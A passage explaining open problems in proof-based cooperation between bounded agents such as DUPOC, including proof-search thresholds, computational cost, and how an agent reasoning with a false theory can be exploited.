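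*Math for AI safety* (2026), a collection of problems for mathematicians, lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. It says a polynomial bound with known constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". It suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific agents, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Each search is finite, so a program could in principle find that k by running the agents with a limit of 1, then 2, and so on. But with an alphabetical search, each character added to the limit multiplies the work by about 100.

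An agent with a high threshold can still be fast, because its running time depends on the order in which it tries proofs. Critch and colleagues note that if both agents tried the right proof first, they would cooperate in a tiny fraction of a second. They conjecture that two copies of DUPOC with a good heuristic search could cooperate on a retail computer, but leave this as an open problem. Results about agents with unlimited resources do not automatically carry over to bounded agents. Bárász and colleagues (2014) proved that a family of unbounded agents can cooperate without being exploited, but added a note in 2021 that nobody had yet proved bounded versions of these results.

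A suitable k also does not protect an agent whose theory is false. Suppose DUPOC(k) uses T–0 and meets a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and cooperates when it finds one. T–0 proves that this opponent will cooperate, so if k is large enough for the proof to fit, DUPOC(k) cooperates. The opponent searches forever and never moves. Critch and colleagues' guarantee that DUPOC never cooperates with a defector assumes that whatever the agent proves is true. With T–0, the players would need a time limit on moves, so that the agent had to prove its opponent would cooperate within it.
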